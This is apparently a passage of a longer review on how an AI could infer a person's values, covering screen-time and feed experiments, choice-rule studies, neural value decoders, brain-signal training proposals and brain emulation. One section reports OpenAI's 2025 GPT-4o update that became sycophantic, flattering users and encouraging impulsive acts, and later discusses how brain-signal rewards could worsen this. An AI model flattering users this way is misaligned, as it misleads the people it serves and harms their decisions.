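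Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to measure how much of their social media use people would prevent if they could. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on their phones. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting.

Randomly chosen participants could use the app to set themselves daily limits. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases participants couldn't override a limit once they had reached it. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced their use of these apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using those limits into the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks of access.

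The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes less per day, a fall of 39%. They still used them 19 minutes less per day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that social media use is partly a habit, so using it today makes a person want it more tomorrow.

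Allcott and colleagues combine these results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they studied, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because the model also counts the habits that people would gradually lose. The 22 minutes was measured fairly directly, while the 48 depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. A policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), based on the same experiment, still gives the share as about one-third.

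Participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic. The surveys also guided people through setting limits to match their ideal screen time, and the researchers suspect that merely offering limits would have had less effect. But the estimate rises when they adjust the sample to look more like the American population.

Both the limits and the payments improved scores on a phone addiction questionnaire and brought people's screen time closer to what they called ideal. It is less clear whether they made people happier. The paid group scored higher on a general index of well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better, but the changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression weren't statistically significant. If self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, people would keep the other 69% even without those problems. People's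 behaviour therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to whether they want to use social media at all, but a poor guide to how much.

### A feed people engage with and a feed they ask for

People might regret how much time they spend on an app, but they might also dislike what it shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm, which predicts what people will engage with, would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed the user both sets in a random order and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one.

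Users rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when this algorithm chooses their tweets. The algorithm therefore held people's attention with political tweets that they said they didn't particularly want. Those tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and seeing the algorithm's selection made users feel worse about their political opponents.

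The gap in ratings is real but small, and there is little sign of it outside politics. It might be larger if people reflected more, because they answered the question tweet by tweet and may not have thought much about each one. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Milli and colleagues next worked out what would happen if a platform gave people what they asked for. From the 20 or so tweets each user had rated, they picked the ten that the user most wanted to see. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan. It also contained less hostility, almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side; attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The algorithm had picked about half of the tweets for engagement, so perhaps people would have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents but had none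 to choose from. But many people, when asked, may also prefer not to hear from their opponents.

An audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, which Kleinberg et al. describe, found that the main feed gave lower rankings to posts by friends of a different race in the United States and to posts by Muslim friends of Hindu users in India. Yet when asked, users valued these posts about as much as those by friends from their own group. Facebook's suggestions of new friends, where people choose more carefully, showed no such pattern. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to worsen the bias.

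So asking people what they want reduced their exposure to political opponents but would have increased their exposure to friends of another race. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose. If so, a designer can't assume that all favouritism is unintentional and have the algorithm correct it.

### Rules that people endorse and then break

These studies compare what people do with what they say they want, and the researcher decides which of the two is the mistake. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people decide this themselves. They presented 110 people, mostly undergraduates, with six rules of rational choice, including transitivity, which requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C. Participants could let a rule choose for them, with real money at stake, or make the choice themselves.

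On average, about 85% of participants chose to follow each rule. To check that they weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered them the opposite of each rule, such as picking C over A in the example above, and only about 10% accepted. All the participants then chose between gambles designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

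Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their choices, and could revise either or neither. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left both unchanged in 37%. The last result is hard to interpret. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original choices in the 47% as mistakes by the person's own standards, but they warn against concluding that breaking these rules is always a mistake.

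Two later studies support the warning. In *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the six rules, but found that people treat violations of only two as mistakes. Those two are transitivity and the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when C isn't available. They suggest that the other rules may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

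Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought that the original design made the rules look too attractive. Next to an absurd opposite, almost any rule seems sensible. They dropped the opposites, let people revise all their choices instead of only the inconsistent ones, and used gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one example, a random draw decides which column of this table applies:

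| Chance of each column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but A has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, and B has a 58% chance. So one of the standard rules requires everyone to choose A. But anyone who chooses A has a 20% chance of getting nothing and learning that B would have paid €30. Someone who would hate that might choose B and stand by the choice.

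Herweg and colleagues found that, where people's behaviour had a clear interpretation, about 70% of rule violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. They could classify about half of their participants. Of these, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one on purpose. Deliberate violations significantly outnumbered mistakes for three of the four rules they tested, but not for the rule that favours gamble A.

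The number of choices that look like mistakes evidently depends heavily on which rules and gambles a study uses. An AI that made Joan's decisions consistent for her would fix some real mistakes, but it would also override some choices she had good reasons for, and it would do so often if the later studies are right.

### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

Chatbots also learn from what people seem to like. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The updated model had become sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

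OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with a combination of reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI notes that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

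Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also looked good, although none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to these doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

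A user who presses the thumbs-up button is responding to a request to judge an answer, not acting absent-mindedly. The case therefore shows that stated preferences can also be hasty, and that an AI can't get a reflective preference just by asking for a rating. It is weaker evidence of how far hasty and reflective preferences differ, because OpenAI gives no figures for what users thought of the flattering answers after more consideration. The company withdrew the update based on its own judgement of what was good for users, some of whom had apparently been enjoying it.

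### Reasons to trust the choice

What people say they want can also mislead an AI, so it shouldn't simply ignore what they do and act on what they say. Joan can say she wishes she ate fewer crisps without giving anything up, and she may say it because it sounds respectable, particularly when her sister is there. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which over half of Americans aged 60 to 79 say they wish they had saved more, but the wish alone doesn't show what they would have been willing to go without. People who think of themselves as readers of long articles may also be irritated by an AI that takes them at their word.

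Even when people choose to limit themselves, they may not really want the limits. Mariana Carrera and colleagues showed that people sometimes agree to such commitments because they are confused or want to please the experimenter. Allcott and colleagues reply that this is less likely in their study, where people kept their limits in place for 12 weeks. People who used the limits also tended to report problems with self-control in other ways. This seems a good reply, and it suggests that stated preferences deserve more weight when people have repeatedly given something up for them.

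The other worry is paternalism. If an AI stops buying crisps because it has decided that Joan doesn't really want them, it has overruled her, and she may disagree. Ludwig and colleagues think that behavioural economists, including themselves, have never properly answered this objection. In one of their field's famous successes, employees save much more for retirement when they are enrolled in a savings plan automatically and can opt out. But whether they are better off depends on whether they find the money by spending less on things they don't need, running up credit card debt or no longer visiting their elderly parents.

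The freedom to opt out helps less than it seems to, because people may stay in the plan without having noticed it. Ludwig and colleagues describe the problem with a simple formula:

error = the choice a person makes − the choice she would make after careful thought

Leaving people alone makes sense if people's errors are close to zero. Nudging people towards saving makes sense if nearly everyone errs in the same direction, but someone who is about to be evicted may need to save less. An ordinary recommender system assumes that errors are random and cancel out. None of these approaches allows for people who make systematic mistakes and also want different things from one another.

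### Helping people to decide for themselves

Ludwig and colleagues propose that algorithms should help each person act on their reflective preferences, given the information available to them. They call this "reflective equilibrium", a term from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it about moral judgements. The algorithm would be something like a good adviser, and its designers wouldn't need to assume that saving more or eating fewer crisps is right for everybody.

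Their model for this is Save More Tomorrow, a savings programme that originally used a human adviser. Of 315 employees approached, 286 wanted the help. The adviser's software usually recommended saving the maximum allowed, but he had noticed that people who heard this tended to give up and do nothing. So he first asked employees how much more they could manage to save, and limited the suggested increase to 5% unless they were willing to do more. Of those who met him, 28% agreed to save more immediately, 56% agreed to start with their next pay rise and 16% decided not to save more.

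An algorithm could give this kind of help to far more people by explaining the options, predicting their consequences and warning about common errors. There is good evidence that explanations matter. In New York City, 47% of people summoned to court for minor offences failed to turn up. When researchers redesigned the summons to make the time and place easy to find, failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points. Some people who had seemed to choose to miss court had probably just not understood the form. Ludwig and colleagues gave the original form to a language model, which produced a much clearer version in a few seconds.

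Ludwig and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a well-known puzzle. A company has spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a new plane when a rival brings out a better, cheaper one. In the original study, 85% of students would have spent the last $1 million anyway. GPT-4o advised ignoring the money already spent. This is sound advice, but they ask whether it would change students' decisions without testing it.

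The closest thing to a test that they report is a randomised trial of a training programme for 2,070 Chicago police officers. Officers practised handling ambiguous situations in a simulator and got feedback on their errors. The training reduced both their use of non-lethal force and their discretionary arrests for minor offences by 23%. This is encouraging evidence that software can help people make better decisions. However, the trial measured results that the researchers considered good, so it doesn't show whether officers came closer to acting on their own considered judgement.

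To measure that, Ludwig and colleagues suggest checking whether decisions are stable. An algorithm could show a small random sample of users new arguments or present the options to them differently. Users who had already thought carefully should be less likely to change their minds. They admit that this measure is imperfect, and a choice can be stable for reasons other than careful thought. Some participants in the experiments on rules kept inconsistent choices when shown the conflict, which may mean that they hadn't understood it. A flattering chatbot could also make someone stick to her first idea by telling her how good it was.

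The proposal also leaves open how the person and the algorithm should divide the thinking. Ludwig and colleagues care about the quality of the decision, not how a person reaches it, so they would let the algorithm do much of the reflecting to save her effort. But the more it does, the more it has to infer what she would have concluded. That brings back the inversion problem and assumes there is a definite conclusion she would have reached. If she does more of the thinking, the algorithm needs less information about her values but has to be better at talking to her. A mother choosing a school for her child, for example, may have trouble putting her priorities into words or may be wrong about what they are.

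The AI could start by telling Joan one morning how many packets of crisps she ate last week and asking how many she wants in the house this week. That would leave the decision with her, but the AI's designers would have decided to ask her in the morning rather than at nine at night.

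## What brain measurements say about values

Whether an AI asks Joan in the morning or watches her at night, it has to infer her values from what she does. Recordings of her brain would give it another source of evidence. They are the only direct access that exists to what goes on in a living person's brain, and they capture very little of it.

Most research on values uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood flow and oxygen that accompany neural activity. It covers the whole brain in some detail, but it is slow, and the person has to lie still in a scanner. Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, is fast, cheap and portable, but it blurs neighbouring areas together and mostly picks up the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Electrodes placed directly on the brain give a much sharper signal from a small area but require surgery.

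### Building a value decoder

A value decoder is a statistical model that uses a recording of a person's brain to estimate how much she values what she is looking at. To train one, researchers need numbers for how much she values various things, which they often get from an auction devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. For example, Joan bids the most she would pay for a packet of crisps, and a computer draws a random price. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she buys the crisps at that price. Otherwise she buys nothing.

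Suppose the crisps are worth £1 to her. If she bids 50p and the price is 80p, she misses a packet she would have been glad to buy. If she bids £1.50 and the price is £1.20, she pays 20p more than the crisps are worth to her. Her best bid is exactly £1, so she has no reason to misstate their value. *Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) reports that people consistently overstate what they would pay when nothing is at stake.

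Joan also looks at pictures of the snacks in a scanner. In the simplest kind of decoder, the software then fits an equation:

estimated value = w₁ × activity in area 1 + w₂ × activity in area 2 + … + constant

The researchers fit the decoder by choosing the weights (the w's) that bring its estimates as close as possible to Joan's bids. They then test whether the same weights work for snacks or people not used in the fitting. If Joan has to choose between two new snacks, the decoder predicts that she will choose the one with the higher estimate.

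*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel, 2014) tried to infer preferences from brain activity recorded when people weren't making decisions. The method was meant for cases where data on choices are missing or unreliable. The researchers modelled the link between people's choices and these "nonchoice" responses, then used the models to predict choices between new items and by new groups of people. They judged the predictions accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible. This is a modest standard, because a feasible method can still be much less accurate than asking someone what she wants.

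Brain responses may also differ when people aren't making a decision. Newton-Fenner and colleagues note that real purchases produce more activity than hypothetical ones in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. They also cite evidence that the brain values things automatically, even when people are making an unrelated judgement. But one study they cover, by Marcus Grueschow and colleagues, found this in only one of three regions. In the other two, activity followed value when people were deciding whether to buy something, but not when they were judging what it looked like.

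### Where activity follows value

Newton-Fenner and colleagues combined 24 fMRI studies that used the auction, with 731 participants. They left out studies that examined only preselected regions, since these can bias the results towards regions researchers already expect to matter. Activity rose with willingness to pay in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the front of the brain near the midline, and in the ventral striatum, a deeper structure involved in reward. It also rose in three areas on the right side, including the anterior insula.

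An earlier meta-analysis, by Bartra and colleagues in 2013, covered a wider range of experiments on reward. It linked the vmPFC and part of the ventral striatum to the value of both money and basic rewards such as food. It also found that activity in the anterior insula could either rise or fall as value increased. *Neural Substrates of Food Valuation and Its Relationship With BMI* used these results to choose which regions to examine. Newton-Fenner and colleagues object that Bartra's analysis mixed up the value of a reward with the pleasure of receiving it.

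Some of these regions may respond to how much something matters, regardless of whether it is good or bad. An auction of pleasant goods can't easily show this, because the goods that matter most to a bidder are usually the ones she values most. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* describes an experiment with 18 participants that used punishments as well as rewards. Activity in the vmPFC followed value but not importance, while activity in the ventral striatum followed both. A strong response to crisps in Joan's ventral striatum could therefore mean that she is looking forward to them or that she dreads them.

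An AI acting for Joan would also have to compare very different things, such as a packet of crisps and a visit from her sister. Some evidence suggests that the brain does this on a common scale. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a review, describes an experiment by Chib and colleagues in which activity in one part of the vmPFC followed the value of money, trinkets and snacks. People can buy all of these in a laboratory, and it is a much bigger step to assume that the same scale covers Joan's wish to be someone who keeps her resolutions.

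These results are averages over many people and many choices, and it is harder to predict what one person will choose from a pair of snacks. Suppose that a decoder's estimates have a correlation of r with the true values, and that both follow bell curves in the standard way. Its chance of ranking two randomly chosen snacks correctly is then:

½ + arcsin(r)/π

If a decoder's estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with how much a person values each snack, the decoder can tell which of two snacks the person prefers about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Over 100 snacks, that correlation would easily pass the usual test of statistical significance, but a shopping assistant that got four comparisons in ten wrong would frustrate its users. To be right 86% of the time, the decoder would need a correlation of 0.9.

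### What the decoder inherits from behaviour

Better scanners would improve the correlation, but the decoder would still be learning to predict Joan's bids. At nine in the evening, when she discounts tomorrow's discomfort, crisps seem to her worth 1.4 more than fruit, although they are really worth 1 less. A decoder trained on bids she makes at that hour will learn to predict 1.4 from her brain activity, while one trained on bids she makes a day ahead will learn to predict −0.6. Both decoders could be extremely accurate, and the recordings wouldn't show which, if either, had learned her values.

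Experiments have found similar shifts in real bids. Newton-Fenner and colleagues include a study by Rihm and colleagues in which people bid more for food after losing a night's sleep, and activity also rose in brain areas involved in food reward. In another, by Hutcherson and colleagues, participants deliberately indulged or restrained themselves. Indulgence strengthened the value signal in the vmPFC, while restraint increased the role of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in self-control. A designer who reads values only from the vmPFC may therefore be favouring indulgence over restraint.

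Anorexia is a more serious case. *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice* compared patients with healthy people, who valued food very differently. In both groups, vmPFC activity was weakly correlated with how much the person valued the food in front of her. The study found no credible difference between the groups in this correlation, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference as large as the correlation itself. If the result holds, a decoder could correctly read a patient's aversion to food without any sign that the aversion was part of an illness. The groups did differ in which other regions supported their deliberation. This might help a doctor, but only because the doctor already has independent reasons to think that one group is ill.

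Brain data can still be useful. When Joan eats fruit on 27 nights out of 100, her behaviour alone doesn't show whether those nights are errors or whether her tastes vary. If recordings made before each choice show that her value signal favours fruit on the nights she goes on to eat it, varying tastes become the more likely explanation.

*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* provides some evidence for this kind of variation. It compared the values participants first gave to items with values revised over the course of their choices. The revised values explained vmPFC activity better, and the original values alone had no effect there that survived the standard statistical correction. Some apparent noise in people's choices may therefore be real change in what they value. This also makes it less likely that the brain stores one fixed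 value for crisps that a scanner could find.

Brain data might also help identify people's motives. In a pilot study by Waskow and colleagues, included by Newton-Fenner and colleagues, 25 people bought music. Activity in several value regions tracked their bids in the auction, but the researchers found no such link when people could pay whatever they liked. Perhaps voluntary payments partly reflected fairness, much as Joan's choice reflects manners when she leaves the last packet for her sister. This null result comes from a small study, but a larger one could test whether brain recordings can separate politeness from taste.

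### One region, several mental states

A researcher who concludes from activity in Joan's vmPFC that she is valuing something is making what neuroscientists call a reverse inference. As Russell Poldrack explained in 2006, experiments show how often a region is active when people are doing a particular thing, but a reverse inference requires knowing how likely it is that people are doing that thing when the region is active. That also depends on what else activates the region.

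Suppose that a region is active in 80% of the moments when someone is valuing something and in 40% of all other moments. If Joan spends half her time valuing things, activity there means a 67% chance that she is doing so:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

If she spends only a fifth of her time thinking about what things are worth, the same brain activity means only a 33% chance that she is doing so at that moment. In an auction, researchers know that she is thinking about what snacks are worth, so the inference is fairly safe. It would be much riskier for an AI that monitored her brain as she went about her day, although the AI would have the most to learn there.

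The vmPFC is certainly active at other times. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, analysed 466 fMRI experiments and found that the regions that respond to value overlap considerably with the default mode network. This network is more active when people aren't doing a set task, and is involved in thinking about oneself and remembering one's life. One of the overlaps is in the middle of the vmPFC. If that area responds when Joan sees crisps, she may want them, or they may remind her of evenings with her late mother.

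The signal may not concern Joan's own preferences. Newton-Fenner and colleagues cover a study by Janowski and colleagues in which people's vmPFC responded when they bid on behalf of someone else. Another study they cover, by Tang and colleagues, linked vmPFC activity to the calorie density of foods, and its title attributes people's valuations to "implicit knowledge" of calories. In a third, by De Martino and colleagues, vmPFC activity reflected both a comparison of values and people's confidence in their choices.

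Knowing how confident Alice was would help explain why she called Bob's bet at poker. But if the same brain region responds to both value and confidence, a strong signal could mean she was sure of her cards or badly wanted the money. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by combining several regions or choosing tasks that separate the possibilities. Reverse inference, which infers a mental state from brain activity, can therefore be sound, but researchers have to establish what a signal means in each new setting.

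### Which signal would be the value?

Even with a perfect decoder, someone would have to choose what it should measure, and the brain contains several candidates. Newton-Fenner and colleagues separate liking something, which is an emotional experience, from wanting it, which is a motivation to get it. The two depend on partly different brain circuits, and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge is best known for arguing that one can occur without the other. By the end of the packet, Joan may still want crisps that she has nearly stopped enjoying. A decoder trained on her bids would mostly detect wanting, while one trained on her ratings of pleasure would detect liking.

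Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, gives a longer list of ways in which people treat things as valuable. In Joan's case, they might be:

| Way of valuing | Joan's case |
|---|---|
| Choosing something, or being disposed to choose it | She eats crisps most nights |
| Having an attitude to it, such as a desire, an intention or a belief that it is good | She intends to eat fewer |
| Having learned to attach value to actions and outcomes, below the level of awareness | Opening the cupboard has come to feel attractive |
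| Being disposed to take pleasure in it, or to learn from it as a reward | Food rewards her without her having to learn that it should |

Butlin asks whether an AI should aim at the last of these, a person's reward function. In his sense, Joan's reward function is her innate disposition to treat some things as valuable for the purpose of learning what else to value. This is narrower than a number for how good each state is for her. Food and some kinds of social contact are rewarding from the start, and injury is the opposite, but she has to learn to value ice cream, books or a particular friend. The reward function is therefore her most fundamental set of values in one sense, since she learned all the others from it and might have learned different ones in other circumstances.

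Butlin judges this target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. He checks such a life against the goods that philosophers commonly list, including pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. There is a reasonable case that it would do well. A high-reward life would contain plenty of food and little physical suffering, as well as friends and family if social rewards require real relationships. Knowledge and achievement seem most likely to be missing, but psychologists have found that people are motivated to learn and explore for their own sake, possibly because making progress in learning is itself rewarding.

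His first reason for pessimism is that a person's brain has to generate its own reward signals from what she sees and tastes, whereas a standard reinforcement learning system receives its reward from outside. On Andrew Barto's view, the learner is therefore something like a little person inside the mind, and the rest of the brain is part of its environment. If so, an AI could give Joan a high-reward life by stimulating her brain directly.

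It is also unclear how reward is related to pleasure. If they are the same thing, a highly pleasurable life would score well even if Joan spent it in Robert Nozick's Experience Machine, an imaginary device that gives people convincing experiences of events that aren't happening. Many philosophers think such a life would be bad. If pleasure is only a signal of reward or one kind of reward, a pleasurable life in the machine wouldn't necessarily score well.

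Finally, people may not have reward functions. The brain seems to use several systems to learn values, and if these respond to different rewards, there is no single function to find. In *Where does value come from?*, which Butlin cites, Juechems and Summerfield suggest that the framework may also not fit animals very well. They ask what could set an animal's reward function and why the animal values the same thing differently in different contexts. They discuss theories in which animals instead track their current and desired internal states. On such a theory, the value of crisps to Joan would depend on how far she was from her desired state.

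Butlin's test seems good, but it is also a normative assumption. A brain scan couldn't show that friendship belongs on the list, or that life in the Experience Machine would be bad. Someone who thought only pleasure matters could accept all of Butlin's facts about the brain and still see nothing wrong with the stimulation.

Another candidate proposed by writers on alignment is the brain's "critic", a system that learns to estimate how good things are. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Human preferences as RL critic values*, one participant accepts that the critic's estimate may be how good things are "according to the human, at that moment in time", but claims that this is surprisingly unhelpful for aligning an AI. Another participant agrees that the critic doesn't completely determine what people do.

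*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarises a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner in which values are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. If Joan sees a friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke. She may gradually develop a value that steers her towards friendship in similar situations. If this theory is right, a brain scan in a hospital in the morning could miss the values that influence Joan's decisions in her kitchen at night.

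*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues that human values lie mainly in a web of concepts that people learn through language, shaped by their culture and history. The reward system attaches good or bad feelings to these concepts, and people can rearrange the concepts by thinking. If so, researchers who study the striatum are studying something that influences values, but most of their content is in other parts of the brain.

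### Proposals to train AI on brain signals

Some researchers want to use brain data in training AI without first settling where values are. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain". The people who rate a chatbot's answers would also wear EEG caps or lie in fMRI scanners, and the training would reward answers that produced a strong value signal. In simplified form, the model would learn to maximise the average of:

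rating score + α × brain signal − λ × log(new probability / old probability)

Each probability is that of giving a particular answer to a particular prompt. The last term penalizes large departures from the old model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The brain signal, weighted by α, distinguishes this method from ordinary training on ratings.

Suppose an honest answer gets a rating score of 3 and a brain signal of 1, while a flattering answer gets a rating score of 2 and a brain signal of 3. Ignoring the last term, the honest answer scores higher only if α, the weight on the brain signal, is below 0.5. The recordings can't determine α, so somebody has to decide how far to trust an involuntary reaction over the rater's own judgement.

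Donoso argues that automatic signals have "a degree of objectivity and immediacy" that ratings lack. These signals are harder to fake, which would help if raters were careless or wanted to please their employer. But immediacy was also part of the problem with the user ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A rater's brain may respond to flattery before she recognises it, so adding the signal could make sycophancy worse.

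Another difficulty with the cheap version of the proposal is that EEG mostly records the cortex, and the ventral striatum lies well below it. Donoso hopes that software will eventually predict fMRI activity from EEG. Training would also involve many answers that no rater had seen, so a second model would have to predict the brain signals for those. The chatbot would then be learning from a predicted brain response, so it would not have direct access to anyone's values.

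The paper is theoretical and doesn't test any of this, but Donoso, who works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, describes experiments on parts of the idea. Several groups have used reward and error signals from EEG to guide robots as they learn. Others have improved image and language models with brain recordings, sometimes from only six or eight people. These results show that brain data can be useful for training, but recognising pictures and correcting a robot's movements are narrow tasks with fairly clear right answers. Donoso rates the existing research on value signals as "low".

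In the experiment closest to the proposal, Donoso reports, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used EEG to align a model's generated images with people's preferences. Donoso says this "possibly" provides foundational evidence for using neural signals in alignment. Images are a favourable case because people can react to them at a glance. A useful signal about a pension plan would be much harder to get, since Joan might need a week and some calculations to know what she thought of it.

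Brain recordings justify the extra equipment only if they improve on what ratings and choices already provide. The natural test is to train one model on behaviour alone and another on behaviour plus brain recordings, then compare how well they predict new choices. Donoso quotes a sensible rule from Mineault and colleagues that brain data are useful when they cost less than behavioural data or when behaviour can't reveal the information. Asking Joan about crisps is far cheaper than recording her brain activity. The case for brain data is stronger when people can't communicate or have a reason to mislead, as Alice might.

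In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) consider fine-tuning AI on brain data and, more ambitiously, inferring the brain's own loss and reward functions, the quantities that its learning reduces or increases. They suggest doing this by combining artificial neural networks trained on particular tasks, inverse reinforcement learning, and comparisons between species related by evolution. Inverse reinforcement learning would still have its usual ambiguity. The other methods could narrow the possibilities, but they might also lead to the kind of answer Christiano expects, that the brain optimises something like reproductive success.

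Mineault and colleagues describe many of the proposals in their survey as "embryonic", and say that these often appear only in white papers, blog posts and short presentations. They recommend reproducing only the brain's beneficial properties, such as the capacity to cooperate, because people also wage war and favour their own groups. That seems wise, but designers must then know which properties are beneficial before they look at the brain.

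Brain interfaces have made more progress in reading speech than in reading values. Donoso cites systems that reconstruct text, with some success, from speech that people imagine, attempt or produce silently in their heads, and suggests that recordings could also reveal "values, motivations, hesitations". Experiments support the first claim, but the second is a hypothesis about what further decoding might achieve. Researchers can check a speech decoder's output against the words the person was trying to say, but they have no such answer for a values decoder. An interface that turns intentions into words could be very valuable to someone who can't speak. But in Yudkowsky's example, Fred intends to ask for box A, which is empty, so an interface that read his intention perfectly would still get him the wrong box.

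## What a complete upload would add

A brain scanner records Joan's neural activity imprecisely, and researchers need data on her choices to train a decoder that interprets the recordings. A complete upload would contain everything in her brain that leads to a choice. An AI could pause the upload, rewind it, change one detail and run it again.

The claim that an AI could "see" values in an upload can mean several things. The AI might look up a quantity that Joan's brain stores. It might put the copy in many situations and watch how the copy behaves, or work out how the copy reaches its decisions. The chances of success differ greatly between these methods, even if the technology works perfectly.

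### How far brain emulation has come

As of late 2026, the largest brain map by number of neurons is of a male fruit fly (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*). It covers over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many. AI software helped trace the fly's neurons from microscope images, but people had to check and correct the results. The human labour was equivalent to 44 years of work, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, a Cambridge laboratory that took part.

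A working copy of a brain needs more than a wiring map, or connectome. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, current maps lack information about key proteins, so they show how neurons connect but much less about what each one does. No experiment has recorded nearly all of an animal's neurons at once in enough detail to catch every spike, the electrical pulse that neurons use to signal. Emulation also has its own identifiability problem, because passive recordings of a brain often fit more than one model of it. The remedy is to interfere with neurons and see what changes.

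Biologists have a complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, but nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. Jeffrey Brown, another student quoted in the article, says that researchers don't agree on what would be "good enough".

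The McGovern article puts a map of the mouse brain another 10 to 15 years away. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, written by the 2025 report's lead author, describes a way to make one in about five years for $100 million. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that it would take up to 17 years and cost more than $7 billion. The same author thinks a human brain could plausibly run on a computer within a few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. The author took up the subject hoping that emulation would help align AI with human values, but is now less certain that it will, given how fast AI is developing.

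How much an AI can learn about someone's values from a copy of her mind depends heavily on the kind of copy. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs, and an emulation as one that produces those outputs through the same internal dynamics. A simulation of Joan might eat crisps on exactly the nights she would and still work nothing like her. Studying the internal dynamics of such a simulation would not teach an AI about Joan's.

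This has already caused confusion with flies. In 2026 the company Eon Systems said it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and released a video of the brain controlling a virtual fly. Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington responded with *The digital sphinx*, in which they connected a model of the roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. They trained an artificial neural network to turn the model's activity into leg movements, and the fly walked.

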